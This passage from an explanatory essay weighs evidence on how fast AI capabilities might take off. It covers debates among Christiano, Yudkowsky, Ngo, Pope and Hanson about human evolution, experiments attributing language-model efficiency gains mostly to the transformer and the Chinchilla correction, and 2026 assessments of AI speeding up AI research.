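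Christiano thinks evolution produces gradual change in the number of surviving offspring, the measure that selection acts on, but can produce abrupt change by any other measure. Similarly, suppose engineers spend 30 years making lorries carry heavier loads and never try to make them quieter. Loads rise by a few per cent a year, but the first engineer to work on noise might halve it in a month.

Christiano adds that selection has no foresight and acts mainly on individuals. Intelligence is extremely valuable to a group that competes with other groups, but a person gains little by passing on knowledge to the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make AI much more useful, somebody will probably find it while AI is still weak. He isn't certain of this, and according to Astral Codex Ten he still gives a fast takeoff about a one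 in three chance.

AI Impacts makes a similar argument. It doubts that early humans were far better than other apes at surviving and reproducing in the short term. It suggests that if breeders had selected for human-like success instead, they could have produced a human-like but somewhat less capable animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain. *Homo floresiensis*, with its small brain and stone tools, slightly supports this idea, although it descended from larger-bodied humans or their relatives and may have inherited much of its ability.

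Christiano also set a limit on how much the gap should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the probability, judged before looking at the gap, that his account of evolution is right. If it is right, we would see a large gap even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The gap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy by at most 1/*p*. Someone who initially gave that view a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, could raise that to at most 33 per cent if *p* is 0.5, or 83 per cent if *p* is 0.05.

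The limit is sound, but it matters only if the account was plausible to begin with. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that theories that explain away the few awkward cases usually deserve a low prior probability.

### Abilities that nobody selected for

Yudkowsky's main reply was that natural selection didn't favour humans for building nuclear power stations either. It favoured them for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, and the brains that could do these things turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. He inferred that a fairly small number of added genes must be able to improve a chimpanzee's performance in a great many subjects at once. If so, AI researchers might come across a similar change.

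This is a good reply to Christiano, whose argument explains why the change came late but not why its effects were so broad. But the threshold view offers another explanation for that breadth. If the change allowed people to learn from one another, they could eventually build up knowledge of any subject, and much of the breadth would come from that knowledge. So Yudkowsky's inference still depends on the biology.

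He conceded that AI might follow a somewhat different path because developers are aiming for generality. He also found it plausible that the first AI with general ability would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But its developers could then give it 100 times as much compute, and he saw no reason why getting from a weak general system to a dangerous one should take years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether an almost complete invention has almost the same effect as the finished one. Yudkowsky pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answered that individual projects often make sudden gains, but the leading projects in a crowded field rarely do, because they have already found the easy improvements. He thought DeepMind's rapid progress at the board game Go was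 to be expected, since a large laboratory had taken over the problem from individual programmers. On his view, the more money developers are already spending on a technology, the less likely one of them is to pull ahead suddenly.

### Whether a simple change would have been enough

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI. He put the probability of the first at 50 per cent and the second at 30 per cent, and stressed that both numbers were very rough.

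Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but lack cultural skills such as language and teaching. He considered three explanations for this:

- **Culture may be of little use without other abilities (40 per cent).** Slightly more accurate copying can keep a skill going for much longer, so a species whose memory and attention were slowly improving could see the value of culture rise steeply, as in the model of accumulating knowledge in the previous section.
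- **Selection may not have favoured culture directly (45 per cent).** Language is useless to a speaker without a listener. Listeners also risk being deceived, and honest speakers may get nothing in return.
- **Cultural skills may be too complex (15 per cent).** A baby's ability to learn a language seems very sophisticated, and might have needed a long period of selection for other mental skills first.

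Only the second of these supports Christiano. If culture is useless or impossible until other abilities are in place, it could appear suddenly even under constant selection for it. The same could be true of some AI abilities.

One commenter objected that the copying argument applies only to a single skill. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might grow smoothly as its copying improves. Ngo thought this was a good point but added that accurate copying matters more when one skill depends on another.

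Ngo had doubts about the second explanation too, because animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting among relatives. He still gave it the highest probability because he could imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong selection. Three thousand years is only about 120 chimpanzee generations, but the maize breeders in the section on gene-association studies changed oil content enormously in about as many. Teaching may be much harder to breed for than oil content, though.

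Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's first question missed the point. Simple changes that made an ape better at culture obviously existed, he said, or humans would not have evolved. He thought the important question was which abilities selection had favoured. He compared this to someone studying physics for years and then taking up abstract algebra. The physicist would learn it unusually fast, and a graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they had been working on something else.

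Ngo then proposed a better test, in which monkeys are bred by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Would they get there much more gradually than our ancestors did? Shah thought so, while Ngo leaned slightly towards no. Nobody can run this experiment, but it would distinguish between two possibilities that we can't separate using our species' history alone. Either selection happened to take an unusual route to intelligence, or every route includes a period of rapid progress.

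### Whether engineers overlook simple changes

Even if natural selection missed something simple, engineers might miss it too. *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, described the limits of simple neural networks, and much of the field then dismissed the approach that AI now relies on. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen a cultural species would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture. AI researchers have humans as an example, but they understand little about how human intelligence works.

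Shah replied that progress would be smooth as long as engineers kept judging their systems by how useful they were, even if the engineers were no cleverer than natural selection. He added that deep understanding can cause jumps, as it did with nuclear weapons, so he found it odd to expect more jumps from less capable researchers. Ngo answered that a field can spend years on the wrong ideas while compute gets cheaper, so that the missing idea has a larger effect when someone finds it.

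Whether the inference carries over depends on how ideas and compute combine. If more compute can substitute for a missing idea, steady growth in compute will smooth out progress. But some ideas are scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows as developers use more compute. Suppose performance rises with the square root of compute, and a new idea raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6. The idea multiplies performance by about 1.6 for a system that uses 100 units of compute and by about 4 for one that uses a million. Ngo guessed that AI had moved towards scale-dependent improvements as researchers stopped building specialised knowledge into their systems.

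Ngo also questioned whether developers optimise for usefulness. They often train a system on whatever they can measure and hope that useful skills will follow. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict text, and its ability to translate or answer questions was a by-product, as culture may have been for our ancestors. Christiano argues that individual training runs do work this way, but that the field as a whole keeps the methods that turn out to be useful. Ngo accepted that this had been true so far but expected it to become less reliable as systems grow more general.

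The way people and machines work together gives Christiano's argument stronger support. An animal has to do everything for itself, so a chimpanzee that was excellent at mathematics but poor at finding food would starve. An AI with equally uneven abilities could still be very useful, because people would do the rest. Ngo told Yudkowsky in 2021 that culture had been such a sharp threshold for our ancestors partly because no other intelligent species was there to do what they couldn't. But people can smooth progress only while they still do some of the work. Once an AI can do the last part of a job that needed a person, the speed of the work no longer depends on how fast people are.

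A commenter pointed out that if Ngo's two questions were independent, the chance that both answers were yes would be only 15 per cent, so Christiano's argument would probably fail. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. He wasn't sure that his questions captured the disagreement, and they left out most other considerations about takeoff. His caution seems justified, because he and Shah couldn't agree on what a yes to the first question would imply.

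### Learning that outlives the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human case has no bearing on AI. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope begins with the fact that animals learn throughout their lives and then die. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, Pope estimates, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

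On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when culture stopped so much learning from being lost. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because they spend most of their compute on training one large model and then keep it. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each new model also uses far more compute than the one before. If each uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would add little.

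Researchers have tried methods in which one learning process designs another, as evolution designed brains. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times as much compute in the inner process, and a later study that removed nearly all of that compute with little loss of performance. He concludes that developers have no good reason to recreate the extreme imbalance between evolution and learning.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that Pope had the biology wrong. Many animals already pass on some of what they learn, through teaching, imitation and other means. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey moves its hand and when it sees the same movement, which could help it copy others. If monkeys had the means to pass on more, and doing so would have been so valuable, it is strange that they didn't evolve to do it. Kulveit suspects that something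 else changed first and made passing on more worthwhile, but says we don't know what it was.

Chimpanzees learned from one another how to open a peanut box, which supports Kulveit's point that some of what animals learn outlives them. But what chimpanzees pass on rarely seems to improve from one generation to the next, and Pope's argument still holds if he says that this improvement was missing.

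Kulveit also doubted that AI wastes so little. A model's network normally stays the same while people use it, so anything the model works out in a conversation is lost unless someone records it or uses it in later training. If developers found an efficient way to combine what millions of copies learn from use, AI might gain something like what our ancestors gained from culture. This is one of the more specific proposals for a threshold that could still lie ahead. The change would probably be less abrupt than the human one, because developers can already save some of this experience and train on it.

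The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a different argument against Pope's conclusion in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. If civilisation had developed through millions of years of steady gains, forecasters would surely have counted this as evidence for a slow takeoff, so the rapid development that actually happened must be at least slight evidence against one. This is correct as a matter of probability, unless we are completely certain of Pope's explanation, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong.

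Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems contributed to AI research or collected their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one culture produced. Mowshowitz replies that both processes look a lot like culture, since each generation would produce better teaching material for the next. Many fast copies of a human-level researcher might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. But estimating how fast AI would improve this way requires knowing how much AI systems contribute to research and what limits them, and the history of apes provides little evidence about either.

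### Starting with human culture

Early humans had very little culture to absorb, whereas language models began with centuries of human writing. Developers have rewarded models for using that writing from the start, and models have gradually become better at this as they have grown. AI therefore seems unlikely to repeat the particular jump that came when our ancestors first began to accumulate knowledge.

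But the same difference could make other improvements take effect faster. A contributor to *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* distinguishes a person's potential to learn from what they can do after an education. Early humans had to wait many thousands of years for a culture that could develop their potential, but an AI that was much better at learning could immediately read everything people had already written.

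An AI can also learn only so much from human writing. To go further, it has to make its own discoveries, and its early progress in learning what people already know may be a poor guide to how fast it will make them.

### Copies, chips and energy

Engineers can also copy and combine designs in ways that natural selection cannot. A useful gene in one ape species doesn't spread to another, which helped our ancestors' lead grow. AI companies can hire one another's staff, read published research and study rival products, so a good idea is less likely to give one company a lasting lead. Such copying doesn't slow the field as a whole, and may speed it up.

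Engineers can make several changes at once, even if each would be useless alone. In evolution, a mutation that depends on another usually can't spread until the other has become common. Engineers can therefore reach some designs that would have taken far too long to evolve. This is a reason to expect faster progress, and possibly larger jumps, than in the human lineage.

Developers can quickly run many copies of an AI once they have trained it, but AI Impacts doesn't think this would cause a jump by itself. Developers can also copy a better music player onto millions of computers, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying makes a jump more dramatic if the first human-level AI is far better than earlier systems, so we still need another reason to expect such an AI.

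The mother's pelvis and the amount of food an animal can find limit the size of its brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Computer chips need much more energy than neurons for some kinds of work, so the data centre isn't as capable as five million people, but AI developers can still increase the size of their systems far faster than our ancestors' brains could grow.

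AI Impacts gives a good reason to doubt that this extra room will produce a jump. If more hardware brought disproportionate gains, developers would already be using as much as they could afford. For a jump to happen, the opportunity would have to appear suddenly, for example because a new algorithm made extra hardware much more useful. AI Impacts said it would find the argument for a jump stronger if individual humans did radically better than apes on mental tests, or if brain size had a large effect on important skills. The results in earlier sections are mixed. Children can solve the three-stage puzzle box alone, but brain size predicts only a little of the variation in people's test scores.

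Yudkowsky also argued in 2021 that human brains can't be joined together or enlarged at will, whereas developers might simply run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was quite difficult at the time to make a trained network use extra compute while running. Developers have since done this by letting models reason for longer before answering and by having many copies work together. Yudkowsky's point is therefore stronger now than in 2021, although these methods arrived in stages and more than one company quickly adopted them.

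### Learning from a single success

Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, and they will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. If the universe has enough planets, this holds whether intelligence arises on one habitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. It weakens the argument that intelligence must be quite easy to find because evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. Shah mentioned an extreme case, in which a single, extraordinarily lucky mutation changed 50 things at once and culture needed all of them. He didn't believe this had happened, but the existence of humans can't rule it out.

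Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012 how much this selection effect weakens evolutionary arguments about AI. Evidence from ravens and octopuses avoids the problem, because they are not our ancestors and didn't have to become clever for us to exist. Their abilities suggest that evolution can produce a fair amount of intelligence without extraordinary luck. But no other lineage has produced science, so this evidence doesn't show whether evolution needed such luck for the step that matters most to the dispute.

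Timing also suggests that the step from ape to human was not extremely improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter considered steps so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where *n* such steps all happen within the habitable period *T*, the average gap between them is *T*/(*n* + 1). With five steps in five billion years, that is about 830 million years. The chance that a particular gap is shorter than *t* is 1 − (1 − *t*/*T*)ⁿ, which is about 1.5 per cent for 15 million years. Great apes have existed for roughly that long, so it would be surprising for such an improbable step to have come so soon.

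The calculation assumes that the step could not have begun before there were great apes, and that Carter's model is roughly right. It suggests that this last step was not astronomically difficult, but it doesn't show whether the step took a few deep changes or many small ones, or how long it would take engineers.

Because of a related selection effect, we should expect some gap between ourselves and chimpanzees on any of the three views. The first species on a planet to wonder about its own intelligence will be ahead of all its living relatives, however gradually it got there. So only the size of the gap and how fast it opened can help us choose between the views.

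## What the record of AI progress shows

AI researchers can take a modern system, put back one outdated part, train it again and measure how much worse it performs. Nobody can similarly rebuild a human without one of the mutations that separate us from apes and see which abilities disappear. Researchers can also train an old design and a new one on the same text, which is a far more direct way to compare deep ideas with small ones than fossils or genomes allow.

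In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did both with language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On that estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. Such a steady rate looks like the result of many modest improvements by many people.

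### Putting the old parts back

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, out of some 50,000 possible ones.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a very small modern model, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They swapped one part at a time for an older alternative and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to reach the same loss.

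| Newer method | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How far each parameter moves at each training step | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | The calculation inside each layer | 1.17 |
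| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the steps changes during training | less than 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. For four of the newer parts, that product was 3.55, but putting the four old parts back at once lost only a factor of 1.33. Between the type of network that led the field in 2012 and the modern type, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare putting an old part back to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T ever did, because the rest of it was built for a different engine. Experiments that disable one gene in a living animal could likewise exaggerate how much the gene added when it first appeared.

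Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other research. The estimated gains were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these together and by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. At this scale, ten years of small improvements added surprisingly little, which counts against the many-small-gains view for this part of AI.

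### Two changes that grew with compute

The team found most of the missing progress by comparing networks at different sizes. The older type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed amount of memory. At each token, it calculates how much of that memory to erase, what to add and what to pass on. It can use a name from 500 words earlier only if it has preserved the name through every update since. Reading in order also makes poor use of chips that are best at doing many calculations at once.

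The transformer, introduced in 2017, keeps the earlier tokens available. For each position in the text, a step called attention calculates how relevant every earlier token is and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. The transformer can therefore use a name from 500 words back as easily as the previous word. During training, it can also process every position in a passage at once.

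Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. For each type, the loss followed *L* − 1.9 = *AC*^(−α), where *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for transformers of roughly the 2017 design and 0.093 for modern ones. Years of refinement after 2017 therefore hardly changed how quickly transformers improved with compute.

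Even a small gap between the exponents implies very different amounts of compute. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or about *C*^1.33, so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows roughly as *C*^0.33.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large and learn from 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that this gave large models too little text. By one of their formulas, the same increase in compute called for a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this,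 and the correction was named after it.

Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain from the Chinchilla correction. The gain is a factor of 1.2 for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², which they take as a typical budget for a leading model in 2023, and about 18 at 10²⁴. At the 2023 budget, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a factor of 352 before the correction. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the correction and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72 per cent, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 per cent.

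This is the strongest evidence from AI for the few-insights view, but it supports that view only partly. The Chinchilla correction fixed a mistake about how to allocate compute and did not change the architecture. The transformer also combined several earlier ideas, including attention, which translation systems had used since 2014, and shortcut connections between layers, which came from image recognition. The experiment measured the combined effect of these ideas, which someone else might count as four or five insights.

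### How one idea can look like many

Suppose developers adopt a new method in 2018 that is five times as efficient as the old one, and its advantage grows as compute to the power 0.3. They never improve the method, but they increase their compute tenfold every two years. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, the advantage grows from 5 times in 2018 to about 10 times in 2020, 20 times in 2022 and 40 times in 2024. Anyone measuring progress against the old method would see efficiency double every two years and might attribute this to many small discoveries, even though the method had not changed since 2018.

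The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve when compared with an ordinary transformer.

This helps explain why earlier researchers gave the transformer much less credit. Ho and colleagues summarised its advantage as a single factor of 7.2 (plausible range 3.3 to 45.7) and attributed about 20 per cent of nine years of progress to it. If the advantage kept growing after 2017, much of that growth would have looked like progress from other sources.

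Scale-dependent improvements can also be hard to recognise when they are new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which draws on an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, estimates that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Some methods might even do harm in small experiments and help in large ones, so a laboratory with little compute could test the best idea in the field and reject it.

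The totals have changed between versions of the paper. In a summary of an early version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team credited the two changes with 91 per cent of the gains, though that figure was for the larger compute budgets of 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for a 2026 conference gives a total of 6,930 for 2012 to 2023, and a revised text that cites work as late as September 2026 gives 3,360 for the same period. The share of progress from scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90 per cent throughout, so it is more trustworthy than any of the totals.

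### What the experiments leave out

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiment used around 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so applying the results to leading models of 2023 means extending the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total would change if the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two changes still accounted for most of the total.

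The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. The team put similar effort into tuning both kinds of network, but the rest of the field has spent years learning how to train large transformers and has hardly tried to do the same for LSTMs. Finding better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap.

Better data may also explain some of the missing progress. The total of 3,360 leaves out the estimated factors of 3 for better text and 1.6 for better tokens. Including both would raise the total to about 16,000, fairly close to Ho and colleagues' figure, and reduce the share of the two big changes to about 74 per cent. The estimate for data is uncertain, since one study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found a tenfold gain from a single carefully filtered collection of web text.

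The AI researcher Steven Byrnes puts more weight on data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to a factor of about 10, or 30 per cent a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from making fuller use of the chips and 8 from better training text. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show how costs could fall rapidly mostly for reasons other than deep ideas.

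Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After the main stage of training, developers train models to follow instructions and reward them for solving problems step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times the compute in the main stage, although the models cost more to run. Byrnes also considers methods that let a model use much longer documents very important, but he can't quantify their effect. If many of these later gains were small and independent, the many-small-gains view could be right about usefulness even if it is wrong about loss.

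Forethought, by contrast, suspects that several of these gains are scale-dependent too. Rewarding a model for correct answers works only if it sometimes produces them, and small models may do so too rarely to learn much. Two studies that Forethought cites also suggest that mixture-of-experts designs gain more as compute grows. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. But if either is right, there were at least three large scale-dependent changes, and Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 is too low.

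### What follows for takeoff

Forethought reports, using the earlier version's figures, that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the compute developers actually used, but would have risen only 155-fold if they had been limited to 10¹⁸ operations. Most of that smaller gain also came from replacing LSTMs. These figures suggest that AI systems trying to improve themselves on a fixed supply of chips would progress more slowly than past trends imply.

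Forethought adds that the same finding could make a fast takeoff more likely. If each new level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, the methods available at future levels might be much better than any so far, and we could infer little about them from past progress. Both arguments are reasonable, and the evidence doesn't yet favour either.

Byrnes thinks the record supports a view he associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best that an approach can do with the data and hardware they have. Christiano uses a similar idea to argue for gradual progress. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, one that needs little compute and no human text, and he thinks researchers would perfect it just as quickly. The history of language models can't show whether such an AI is possible, which is the most important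 part of his argument. Byrnes also says that he has no experience of training language models and that the comparison is not very strong evidence.

Forethought also compares scale-dependent methods with the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate's can. The measured exponents give this comparison only weak support. Suppose a better learning rule's advantage grew with compute at the same rate as the transformer's, and a human brain used six times as much compute to learn as a chimpanzee's, because it has three times as many neurons and learns for twice as long. The rule's advantage would be only 6^0.33, or 1.8, times as large in the human. Brains may follow a different exponent, but scale dependence of this strength would explain little of the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees unless something else, such as culture,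 amplified it.

### Applying Hanson's test

Hanson's test for an important architecture is an improvement by a factor of 10 or 100. The transformer seems to pass when the improvement is measured in compute, since its advantage was a factor of about 6 in the smallest comparison and 352 at the scale of 2023. But the result depends on the measure, as it does for jumps in technology generally. By the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations would have a loss of about 3.2, and a 2017-style transformer trained with the same number would have a loss of about 2.7. The transformer thus removes about 40 per cent of the avoidable loss, which sounds much less dramatic than a factor of 352.

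Hanson also doubted that a better architecture would put one team suddenly far ahead, and the record supports him on that point. Google's researchers published the transformer, other companies adopted it, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. A deep insight can therefore account for much of a field's progress without giving its discoverers a lasting lead. If Google had kept the design secret, its lead might have lasted longer and would have become more valuable as computers improved.

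### Scoring the 2008 debate

The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which appeared before these experiments, identifies predictions in the debate that later events could test. It compares how much those events would have surprised someone who held each view.

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, the hand-built store of facts that Hanson had considered promising. He also expected AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain onto a computer, and this looks right so far. Hanson did better in expecting AI designs to converge, so that one group's improvements would be useful to others. According to the retrospective, he also did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, but later AI successes depended on enormous increases in computing power. Overall, the author judged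 that Hanson had done slightly better, but accepted that someone who weighed the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

Readers disputed several of these scores. One pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about AI systems exchanging what they have learned. Another inferred from Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc that he expected each skill to need its own engineering, so a single network with many skills should have surprised him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. A third complained that a prediction was probably too vague to count as one if people still argue about whether it came true.

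The most relevant dispute was over compute. A reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper on transformers than from a shipment of modern chips, because they could have worked out from the design what hardware to build. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that both sides were partly right. The transformer would have been only several times better than what researchers already had if they were using very little compute. Without it, researchers with modern chips would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match today's models. Most of the gain came from having both, much as Yudkowsky thought better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable to our ancestors.

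The retrospective left open whether progress had come from a few insights or many, but its author leaned towards Hanson's view, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred small improvements to GPT-3. A reader replied that the main difference was far more compute and the engineering needed to use it. The later experiments weaken the author's case, since small improvements to the training method seem to add up to little. But GPT-4 also benefited from better data and later stages of training, which the experiments didn't cover, so they don't settle the question.

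### Where gains came from in 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and their effect on its speed is another kind of evidence. The evaluation group METR studied this effect for 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

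The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At the central estimate of double speed, a year of progress puts Anthropic only one year ahead of its old trend, which is much less than the jump that the strongest forms of the few-insights view predict. The speed-up could still be the beginning of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky's side expects. That depends on whether each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

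Anthropic says its model Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. If progress depended almost entirely on rare ideas like the transformer, automating that work should have made little difference. METR's estimate is therefore modest evidence that small gains matter. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether one new method caused much of the acceleration.

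Google DeepMind's safety report for the model *Gemini 4 Argon*, published in October 2026, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. This is the company's own assessment, and it doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which concerns a different company. The finding also fits any of the three views, because AI could be slow to speed up research whether progress comes from a few deep ideas or from many small ones.

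In July 2026, researchers who tested AI agents on AI research reported early evidence that the agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the work. They identified five ways the agents failed, and when they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, it failed in the same ways.

This suggests that AI is closer to automating the engineering than the rest of research. It isn't evidence for any one of the three views over the others, since finding even a modest improvement can take more than engineering. A more direct test would be to have AI systems invent new training methods, including some whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute. An AI that could run only small experiments might discard those methods, just as a human team with the same limit might have discarded the transformer.
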